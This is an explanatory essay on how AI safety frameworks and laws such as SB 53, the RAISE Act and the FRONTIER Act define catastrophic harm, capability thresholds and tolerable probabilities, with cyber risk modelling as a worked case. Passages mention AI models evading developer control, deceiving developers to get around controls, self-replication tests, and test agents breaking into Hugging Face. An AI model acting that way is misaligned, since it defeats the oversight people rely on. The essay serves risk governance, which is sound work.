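# Measurable and verifiable criteria for catastrophic risk in AI safety frameworks

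## Safety frameworks and what makes a claim in them measurable

A safety framework is a company's policy for identifying, measuring and limiting catastrophic risks from the advanced AI models it builds. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks cover help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Some also cover loss of control, where AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop them. The central promise is usually that the company will add stronger safeguards or stop if a model proves able to do something dangerous.

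Whether anyone can tell if a company has kept a promise in its safety framework depends on how the company worded the promise. This now matters legally because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

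### From the first policy to the Seoul commitments

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, when the organisation was called ARC Evals. Anthropic was the first company to adopt it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect on 19 September 2023 and sorted models into "AI safety levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause the scaling of its models whenever its safety measures fell behind their abilities. It has since rewritten the policy (version 3.0 dates from February 2026), but the original is still worth examining because it gave two very different tests for the same level, ASL-3.

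Under the autonomy test, a model would count as ASL-3 if it reached a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of tasks in an appendix, chosen to show early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help. Under the misuse test, it would count if access to it would "substantially increase the risk" of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. Two competent testers with the same model and task list should agree on the autonomy result. They could still disagree about misuse even if they agreed on every fact, because Anthropic did not specify how large an increase in risk would be substantial. Anthropic admitted that evaluations for misuse were "fundamentally difficult" and that experts disagreed about the threats.

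In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, AGORA copy), they agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable", explain how they chose those thresholds, and monitor how close each model came to them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds. The companies could define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which the model is used. The last line reads, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but the signatories did not specify who should be able to make that assessment.

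According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, and nine of those frameworks contained capability thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now asks its signatories for risk tiers that "are measurable", but much of the wording in company frameworks is still not measurable. Stelling and colleagues found thresholds that rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition to define them. They gave each of the twelve companies less than a quarter of the available marks for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

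### Compute, capability and risk

How easy a threshold is to apply depends largely on what it is set on. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three options.

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models above 10^25 operations. Developers can count these operations and forecast the total before training starts. But compute is a poor guide to danger, because it only roughly predicts ability, which only roughly predicts harm. Koessler and colleagues would use it as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

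A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. Testing a model's abilities takes more work than counting the operations used to train it, but abilities are more closely related to the harms people fear. A capability threshold still leaves out much of what produces harm: how many malicious people would use the model, how skilled and determined they are, and how well society has prepared.

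A risk threshold sets how likely a harm of a given size may be. Other industries already use them. US aviation rules hold that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Because a risk threshold limits the harm itself, a company can use it to compare cyber risk with biological risk in the same unit. It also makes it harder to decide after testing that whatever risk the tests revealed is acceptable. But the risk is hard to estimate reliably, because nobody has decades of accident records for advanced AI, and a company that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce low estimates.

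Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend first deciding how much risk is too much, then building a risk model, which maps the steps from an AI model's ability to the harm. The risk model is used to find the ability at which the risk would pass the limit. That ability becomes the capability threshold, and day-to-day decisions rely mainly on it. This approach seems right, but the risk modelling step is still weak. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no consensus on what good risk modelling for AI looks like. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but there is no such list for a general-purpose model in open-ended use.

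### Reliability, validity and who can check

Measures used in safety frameworks can be judged by their reliability and validity, as psychologists and engineers judge tests. A test is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Training compute is highly reliable but has low validity as a measure of danger. The yearly chance of catastrophe is the right quantity to estimate, but two teams of experts may give estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

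A pass mark on a capability test can be measurable and still be set at the wrong level. Cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into, are an example. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) draw on a range in which a full attack on a corporate network takes 32 steps. They value it because the environment is repeatable, and they call it the best public proxy for the multi-step ability that companies describe in their thresholds. But they warn that it doesn't directly estimate how often real cybercrime would succeed.

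A measurable criterion is a condition stated with a test procedure and a pass mark, so that two competent testers would reach the same verdict. A verifiable claim is one that somebody other than the developer can check with the evidence and access they have. Anthropic's 2023 autonomy test was much easier to measure than to verify. It covered whatever a model could do after extra training costing up to 1% of the original training cost, and it disregarded safety training, which such a budget could almost certainly undo. Anthropic could run that test, but an outsider would have needed the money for it and either the model's weights or deep access for fine-tuning. A promise to consult outside experts before a release is verifiable, since the experts can confirm it, but it isn't measurable because it sets no pass mark for the model.

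Whether a claim can be verified also depends on who has access to the evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic shared its list of specific chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities that would trigger stronger mitigations only with selected bodies such as the AI Safety Institute. Those bodies may be able to check a claim about the list, but the public cannot. There are decent reasons to keep a list of weapon-relevant skills private, but doing so has a real drawback, because companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay under their own thresholds. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) describes this conflict of interest and includes the view that outside parties should be able to verify thresholds. Anterola and colleagues also worry that if one company adopts triggers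 that are weak or hard to audit, its rivals will come under pressure to do the same.

### The five links of a complete claim

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses a method borrowed from older industries to connect a test score to a harm. It starts from a risk tolerance, the most risk a developer will accept, stated as a severity and a probability. It then translates that tolerance into a risk indicator and a control indicator, which are measurable proxies for how dangerous the model is and how well the safeguards work. In a fictional example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the company must maintain security level 3, a grade of protection against theft of the model, to keep the risk of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year.

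Four links appear there: the harm ($500 million), the tolerated probability (1% a year), the risk indicator (the Cybench score) and the control indicator (the security level). The fifth is the evidence that would let a reader confirm the score, the security level and the reasoning that connects them to the harm. Campos and colleagues ask for this evidence elsewhere, proposing that independent parties vet the tests and run their own. A claim can fail at any of the five links, even if the other four are precise.

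If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching threshold. Fixing any two of the tolerance, risk threshold and control threshold determines the third. In the simplest case, suppose a model with a certain score would, without safeguards, create a yearly probability *r* of the harm, and that safeguards prevent a share *c* of it. The remaining risk is *r*(1 − *c*), so keeping it at or below a tolerance *T* requires *c* ≥ 1 − *T*/*r*. If *r* is 10% and *T* is 1%, the safeguards must prevent 90% of the harm. If the best available safeguards prevent only 80%, then at the same tolerance the company can accept a model with *r* no higher than 5% and must hold back anything more capable. Campos and colleagues think developers are usually in this position, because few mitigations exist for the gravest risks and capability is therefore the quantity they can adjust.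 They want development paused when the required control can't be achieved.

A benchmark score does not give *r* directly. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts, in structured rounds, which task a model would have to complete to add 10 percentage points to the probability that a criminal group gets malware into a large listed company. They acknowledge that such links between scores and harm are still difficult to establish. The Cybench sentence also has a gap, which its precision makes easy to miss. Security level 3 protects the model from theft but doesn't stop a paying customer from misusing it through the ordinary interface. Covering that misuse would require a separate control indicator, such as how often testers can get around the model's safeguards through prompting.

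### Rewriting "meaningful uplift to novices"

A typical promise in a safety framework is "If the model gives meaningful uplift to novices trying to make a biological weapon, we will apply stronger safeguards." Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of causing harm above what it would be with their other tools. OpenAI's April 2025 threshold has similar wording. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, found slight variations on the same idea across the frameworks of the Forum's member companies, which include Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. It also lists what the idea leaves open. To test the promise, an outsider would have to settle the following questions.

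Safety frameworks have differed on who counts as a novice. OpenAI meant anyone with a basic relevant technical background, Anthropic meant people with a basic education in science or engineering, and Amazon meant anyone who is not an expert in the subject. A biology graduate and a software engineer would give different results in a test, so a measurable claim needs a narrower definition, such as adults with a science degree and no laboratory experience.

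Measuring how much a model adds to risk requires a baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Anthropic uses the online resources of 2023, and Amazon uses whatever else is publicly available at the time. With a moving baseline, each new model is compared with earlier ones, so it may look harmless even as the absolute danger grows. A fixed year avoids this problem but becomes outdated, and testers can't recreate the internet of 2021 for volunteers. Blocking all AI tools for the comparison group is a workable approximation.

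An uplift trial cannot ethically have volunteers build a weapon, so it needs a harmless substitute, such as a laboratory procedure that uses similar techniques on a safe organism. This makes the trial less valid, because growing a safe organism is not the same as producing and releasing a dangerous one. Anthropic had in mind attackers with funding and up to a year to work, but a trial that long might finish after the model's successor was on sale. An eight-week trial is practical but probably understates what a patient attacker could do.

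Suppose a company defines meaningful uplift as a rise of 10 percentage points in the success rate. If 5% of people succeed without the model, a trial needs about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. Suppose 7 of 140 people succeed without the model and 15 of 140 succeed with it. The difference is just under 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 12. The company would continue if its rule were to stop only on proof of uplift, but would stop if its rule were to do so unless the trial ruled out a 10-point rise. Because the same result can lead to either decision, the company has to state its rule in advance.

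**Which version of the model, and what happens next?** A model that refuses to answer will show little uplift until somebody removes the refusals, so the test should use a version without them. "Stronger safeguards" needs a pass mark too, and the whole thing needs an outside checker. With invented figures throughout, the promise might now read:

> We will recruit 280 adults with a science degree and no laboratory experience, and give a random half of them the model with its refusals removed. The other half will have the internet without AI tools. Everyone will attempt the same published stand-in procedure for eight weeks. If the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates reaches 10 percentage points, we will not release the model until an outside team, given 200 hours to try to get past our safeguards, can get correct answers to no more than one of 50 fixed questions. We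 will publish the results and let a named institute repeat both tests.

An outsider with the right access could test that version. It is also long and expensive, and every number in it is open to dispute, which helps explain why companies prefer the short version. It has only three of the five links: a risk indicator, a control indicator and a provision for evidence. It doesn't explain why the limit is 10 points rather than 3 or 30. To justify that figure, the company would have to estimate how many people would try, how many would still fail because they lacked a laboratory or materials, and how many deaths a success would cause. It would then have to say what yearly chance of those deaths is too high.

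## Defining catastrophic harm and an acceptable probability of it

Two US states and several AI companies have given figures for how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic. The figures differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and none comes with a numerical probability.

### The published definitions

Anthropic's 2023 policy described a catastrophe as "large-scale devastation" and gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. An AI model had to cause the harm directly, and the harm had to be one that would not have happened without it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 used similar figures, defining "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 set much lower thresholds of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion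 in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure.

California's legislators set an even lower casualty threshold. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. An earlier version of the bill, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, had the same $1 billion threshold for damage but set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people.

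New York followed California when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026. According to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act aligns key definitions with SB 53. The amending bill for the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two figures and list of conduct as SB 53. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026), a bipartisan bill, also has them but adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons.

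In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a different federal draft. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The reported list does not include chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

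| Document | People | Damage | Required link to AI | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic policy, 2023 | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Direct cause, and no harm without the model | No wording |
| OpenAI framework, 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None in the definition | No wording |
| xAI framework, 2025 | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | "Foreseeable and non-trivial" |
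| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | Material contribution, through listed conduct | "Foreseeable and material" |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | Material contribution, through listed conduct | "Foreseeable and material" |
| Draft bill, October 2026 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | Biological weapon, cyberattack or evading control | Foreseeable and imminent |

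Real events can fall between these thresholds. US officials estimated that NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage, which is ten times the threshold in the state laws but a small fraction of OpenAI's. A company that prepared only for harms on OpenAI's scale could ignore the risk of a similar attack driven by AI, but California's law would require the company to address it.

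California uses these figures to determine which risks a company must cover in its safety framework, while the October draft would use them to limit the government's power. Under the draft, a foreseeable and imminent risk of 40 deaths would not be enough to block a model.

### What counts as one event

Both state laws count harm "arising from a single incident" but leave "incident" undefined. Suppose criminals use a model to attack 200 hospitals over six months, and each attack costs $10 million. If the campaign is one incident, the damage is $2 billion and the model has contributed to a catastrophe. If each attack is a separate incident, each causes damage equal to 1% of the threshold. The earlier version of SB 53 addressed this problem by covering a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.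 Before passing the bill, the legislature broadened the definition by halving the casualty figure, but it also removed the words that most clearly covered a long campaign.

OpenAI's definition has no limit on time or on the number of events, so in principle many small frauds could add up to severe harm. In this respect it is broader than the state laws, although its thresholds are much higher.

The laws also differ from Anthropic's 2023 definition on causation. Under the laws, a model can "materially contribute" to an attack that might have happened anyway, whereas Anthropic counted only harm that would not have occurred without the model. New York's lawmakers had earlier considered a stricter test, under which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That wording refers to likelihood, but it concerns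 who is responsible for a harm and doesn't limit how much risk a developer may take.

SB 53 excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's model gives it too, which avoids the moving baseline described earlier. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act also exclude falls in share prices from property damage. Otherwise, a modest hack of a large listed company could cause more than $1 billion in damage through the fall in its share price alone.

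### Why a harm figure is not a tolerance

A risk tolerance needs both a severity and a probability. Two companies could adopt California's definition word for word, yet one could release models with a 1 in 10 yearly chance of such a catastrophe while the other accepted no more than 1 in a million. Words such as "material" and "non-trivial" rule out negligible chances, but they don't distinguish between these two companies. SB 53 defines the severity but lets developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which leaves the acceptable probability up to them.

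Industry executives sometimes give a probability without defining the harm or the time period it covers. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. This is also a forecast for the whole field, so it doesn't commit Anthropic to any limit.

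Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has published a probability limit for a harm almost exactly the size of California's threshold. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) proposed treating the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. Officials based the figure on the risks that society had seemed willing to tolerate around the refineries and gas terminals of Canvey Island, on the Thames. One can argue that this limit is too lax or too strict for an AI model, but it is specific enough to debate.

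The proposed FRONTIER Act instead defines an acceptable level of mitigation as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This test considers probability but sets no maximum. Suppose a model brings $10 billion in benefits each year, and the only possible catastrophe would cost $1 billion. Read literally, the test is satisfied even if the catastrophe is certain. If the catastrophe would cost $300 billion, the model passes as long as the yearly chance is below 1 in 30. Both results are far looser than the limits in other dangerous industries, and neither accounts for the possibility that the benefits and the risk fall on different people.

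### How nuclear power and aviation use numeric limits

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a safety goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt accidental death that people living near a plant already face. Americans' yearly chance of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000, so the added risk should stay below roughly 1 in 2 million per year.

Deaths outside a plant depend on the weather, the evacuation and other factors, so the Commission's staff usually use an easier measure, the frequency of serious damage to the reactor core. Their benchmark is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. They call their decisions "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based" because engineering rules and safety margins still apply when the calculated risk is low.

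Regulators derived aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from accident records. They started from a rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of these to faults in the aircraft's systems. That gave a budget of one per 10 million hours for all system faults combined. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible faults that could each destroy it and divided the budget equally, which leaves one per billion hours for each fault. The figure of 100 was arbitrary, but anyone can follow the calculation and propose another number.

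Engineers can use these limits because pumps, valves and sensors fail often enough for their failure rates to be measured. If an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems that each fail once in 1,000 flight hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is 1 in a billion. A few thousand hours of testing can establish each system's failure rate, so engineers can support that estimate without waiting a billion hours. The calculation holds only if the systems fail independently. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 burst over Iowa, and fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems at once.

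Both industries also have investigators who study accidents and near misses, and regulators who set the figure, demand the analysis and can refuse a licence. AI developers have little of this. A model has no parts with known failure rates, and many of the feared harms involve an attacker who looks for remaining weaknesses. No US regulator has set a maximum probability for a catastrophe involving AI.

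### How little a clean record shows

A company might point out that its models have never caused a catastrophe. The value of this evidence is easy to calculate. Suppose each system has the same yearly chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in *n* system-years is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

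(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

By the rule of three, if no catastrophe occurs in n system-years, the 95% upper confidence bound on the yearly probability is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly probability is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore require about 30,000 system-years without a catastrophe, or 1,000 years of continuous use for thirty models. Even the British limit of 1 in 5,000 would require 15,000 system-years. A company that has had five models on sale for two years each has only 10 system-years. If none of them caused a catastrophe, the exact upper bound is about 26% per year.

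After one catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 system-years.

The assumptions behind the calculation also favor AI companies. Developers replace models within months, so several years without a catastrophe from weak models provide little evidence about the risk from a much stronger one. Counting each user or running copy as a separate system would inflate *n* without adding much information, because all the copies share the same flaws and an attacker who finds a flaw in one can exploit it in the rest.

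Nuclear regulators can't rely on a clean record either. The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have at least partly melted down, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the American benchmark. A regulator who believes a modern plant does better has to show it with an analysis of that plant.

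### Modelling the risk instead

A risk model makes up for the lack of historical data on a rare catastrophe by breaking it into steps that are common enough to study. For a cyberattack, the model might calculate expected harm from how many groups try, how often they get in and how much damage follows. Testers can measure some of these quantities directly and ask experts to estimate the others.

The nuclear industry's first large attempt shows how far such a model can be trusted. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Three years later, a review group appointed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. The accident at Three Mile Island followed in 1979. Engineers kept using the method and improved it with data from near misses and from thousands of components.

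Data on near misses would also help AI modellers. California's SB 53 requires companies to report most types of incident only if they have caused death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The federal FRONTIER Act would also cover model thefts and losses of control that hurt nobody. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such a breach would probably be reportable under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53. Modellers could use reports of such events to start estimating how often containment fails.

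Risk estimates are rough for now, so Koessler and colleagues would use a risk threshold to set capability thresholds rather than to decide releases directly. Their example of a risk threshold is a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They think such a rule is currently too hard to evaluate reliably.

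Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe and the best estimate for a finished model is 1 in 20,000, but the true value could be ten times higher or lower. The chance could then be anywhere from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200,000, so the company can't tell whether the model meets the limit. If it has a launch date, it also has a reason to favour the lower probabilities. If it makes the estimate a year earlier, when deciding which test score should trigger stronger safeguards, it can choose a score at which even the pessimistic estimate is within the limit. Outsiders can also criticise the choice before any product depends on it.

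Deriving capability thresholds from a risk threshold doesn't remove the uncertainty in the risk estimates. If the risk model is wrong by a factor of ten, the capability threshold will be wrong too, and a precise pass mark may make people forget how rough the estimate behind it was. But most company frameworks set capability thresholds with no stated risk limit behind them at all. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has followed the same logic as the proposal for decades by using core damage in place of deaths. Koessler and colleagues treat the arrangement as provisional, and think that risk thresholds should arguably play a more direct role if the estimates become more reliable.

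### Several models, indirect causes and unjustified numbers

Even a well-made estimate for one model may be too narrow. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats Anthropic's 2023 policy as a measuring instrument and examines whether its safety levels track catastrophic risk.

One of Kasirzadeh's concerns is that companies assess models one at a time. An attacker might combine several models that each pass their tests, or many systems might together create a danger that none creates alone. Risk also accumulates across companies even if their models do not interact. If twelve companies each keep their yearly risk at 1 in 10,000, and the risks are independent, the public faces a yearly risk of about 1 in 830. A limit on the total risk to society would therefore have to be divided among developers, much as aviation regulators divided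 theirs among possible faults. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models interact, though she doubts that the results would carry over well to the real world.

She also argues that a focus on harm "directly caused" by a model leaves out longer causal chains. For example, AI development might feed an arms race that ends in war, or AI-written misinformation might slowly erode trust in democratic institutions. The later laws partly meet this objection, because "materially contribute" is broader than "directly caused", and SB 53 excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model didn't materially contribute. But the single-incident rule still excludes almost all slow, cumulative harm.

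There is a reasonable case for leaving indirect harms out of the definition. Nobody knows how to test a model before release for its effect on an arms race, and a threshold that included such effects would be impossible to apply. It is probably better to handle these harms through other policies. Similarly, one of Kasirzadeh's proposals is to supplement safety frameworks with additional ones that cover collective and indirect risks. A company that keeps its framework narrow should avoid presenting it as a complete account of how AI could cause a catastrophe.

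Her complaint about numbers applies to the laws as much as to the companies. She asks why a threshold should be 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000, and warns that a developer could argue for a higher figure to place its model in a lower risk class. California's legislators gave no reason in SB 53's findings for choosing either 50 people or $1 billion. The ratio of money to people also varies, from $10 million per casualty in xAI's framework to $20 million in the state laws and about $100 million in OpenAI's framework. For comparison, the US Department of Transportation has recently used about $13 million per death prevented when weighing the costs of safety rules.

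Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but a debatable number is still easier to apply than "large-scale". That seems sufficient for a law that decides which risks companies must report on, where the exact cut-off matters little. The justification matters more when the number decides whether a model goes on sale or whether a government may intervene. Lawmakers should at least revisit the number. SB 53 provides for a yearly review of which models and developers it covers, but not of its harm figures. With 3% inflation, $1 billion will be worth about a quarter less in ten years.

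### Who may set a tolerance for the public

Kasirzadeh describes the choice of thresholds as a question of "authority and power in defining the value of human life". Some reactions to the October draft raised a similar concern. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that critics, unnamed in its headline summary, accused the bill of letting technology firms "dictate acceptable body counts". The charge is partly unfair, because Congress would still have to pass the bill, and its figures closely follow those that California's elected legislature had already adopted. But the company that drafted this limit on government power would itself be subject to it.

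A stronger objection is that most of the people whom an engineered pathogen might kill had no say in the release of the model that helped make it, whereas airline passengers choose to fly and get something in return. A company also earns the revenue from a release but bears only a small part of the potential loss, so its own tolerance for risk is likely to be too high. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are ultimately the most appropriate bodies to define risk thresholds.

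Regulators may not be ready to set a maximum probability of catastrophic harm. The accord that AI executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary, as the Associated Press notes, and relies largely on internal and external auditors. The nonprofit Fathom (2026) argues that legislators shouldn't write detailed rules, because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law. It supports the FRONTIER Act's plan for a single public standard of adequate mitigation, with licensed independent bodies developing the tests. Fathom's argument is a good one against putting a particular test into law, but a weak one against a maximum probability, which doesn't depend on the technology. The British limit of 1 in 5,000 would mean the same thing for a model built in 2030 as for one built today. Without such a limit, each licensed body would in effect choose its own.

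Until a regulator sets a limit, companies accept some level of risk every time they release a model, whether or not they write it down. If they published a figure and the reasoning behind it, others could see that choice and object to it. A company's provisional figure could become the standard just because it came first, so it would make sense to give it an expiry date and publish the objections alongside it.

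A national regulator would solve only part of the problem. A reactor accident mostly threatens the surrounding region, but a pathogen or self-spreading malware could cross borders within days, and people in Lagos or Jakarta can't vote on rules set in California. Kasirzadeh proposes international working groups of AI researchers, ethicists, economists and policymakers to justify the figures and decide how often to review them. She warns that different standards in different countries could themselves cause conflict. A country that wanted to attract developers would also have a reason to choose the weakest standard.

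## Turning a cyberattack threshold into a measured trigger

Researchers have come closer to a measurable criterion for cyberattacks than for any other catastrophic risk. Attacks happen every day, so police and security firms have records of what they cost, and testers can safely let a model attack a simulated network. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues combined both kinds of evidence to estimate the harm a model might add and to propose a trigger for stronger safeguards.

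### What the companies' thresholds require

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two cyber levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and use of relevant software flaws. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

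Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has one cyber level, for a model that helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy listed destructive cyberattacks as a possible danger but left the threshold undecided. Version 3.0 dropped the category, although the company still tests for it.

OpenAI defines its levels by what a model can do, while DeepMind defines its level by the harm a model adds, so a model can meet one company's threshold but not the other's. A model that can automate attacks but never leaves its developer's computers could be High under OpenAI's wording and still add almost no expected harm. Neither company gives a number for "reasonably hardened" or "severe". Anterola and colleagues still think that OpenAI's High and DeepMind's level describe roughly the same danger,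 and that the companies could agree on a common minimum there. They don't think this is possible for Critical, which has no counterpart at the other two companies.

### Six steps from a test score to a harm

To compare a capability with a harm, a company needs a risk model that connects them. The most developed method comes from the research organisation SaferAI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues count both among the few publications that lay a foundation for modelling AI risk.

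The modellers first combined every type of attacker, target and method, which gave 560 possible scenarios. They removed the implausible and repetitive ones and kept nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

The second step breaks each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. It then divides the chance of success into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Finer stages are easier to match to a test, but they force the modellers to guess which path an attacker would take.

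Third, they estimate each factor for a world without useful AI, mostly from incident data of the previous two or three years. To test whether expert review would catch mistakes, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer in a field with unusually good data.

The fourth step is to choose a risk indicator. Murray and colleagues use three main tests:

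- It must be unsaturated, meaning that the best models still score well below the maximum. Otherwise it can't tell a strong model from a stronger one.
- It must be validated, meaning that researchers accept it as a good measure. Citations and use on well-known leaderboards serve as rough evidence.
- It must be risk-relevant, meaning that its tasks resemble what an attacker would have to do in the scenario.

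The researchers prefer benchmarks to uplift trials because a trial is expensive and its result applies to one model that may soon be obsolete. For the cyber study, they examined about two dozen benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because the questions were multiple choice or another AI graded the answers. They kept Cybench, which has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Neither benchmark covers tricking employees, an important part of several scenarios, so the estimates for that part are extrapolated.

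In the fifth step, experts connect the indicator to the four factors. They assume that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group using that model would be to complete a given stage of an attack. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts discuss their answers and then estimate again.

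Finally, a computer draws a value for each factor from one expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times with different experts and values produces a distribution of possible yearly damage for a model with a given score.

### How far experts agreed on the cyber estimates

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and even that required each expert to make 50 estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different kinds of security expert.

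The ransomware scenario allowed a comparison between human and simulated experts. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Once multiplied together, the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The human experts also disagreed widely with one another about quantities, and more so as the benchmark tasks became harder. Their disagreement was therefore greatest for the most capable models, which a threshold is meant to catch.

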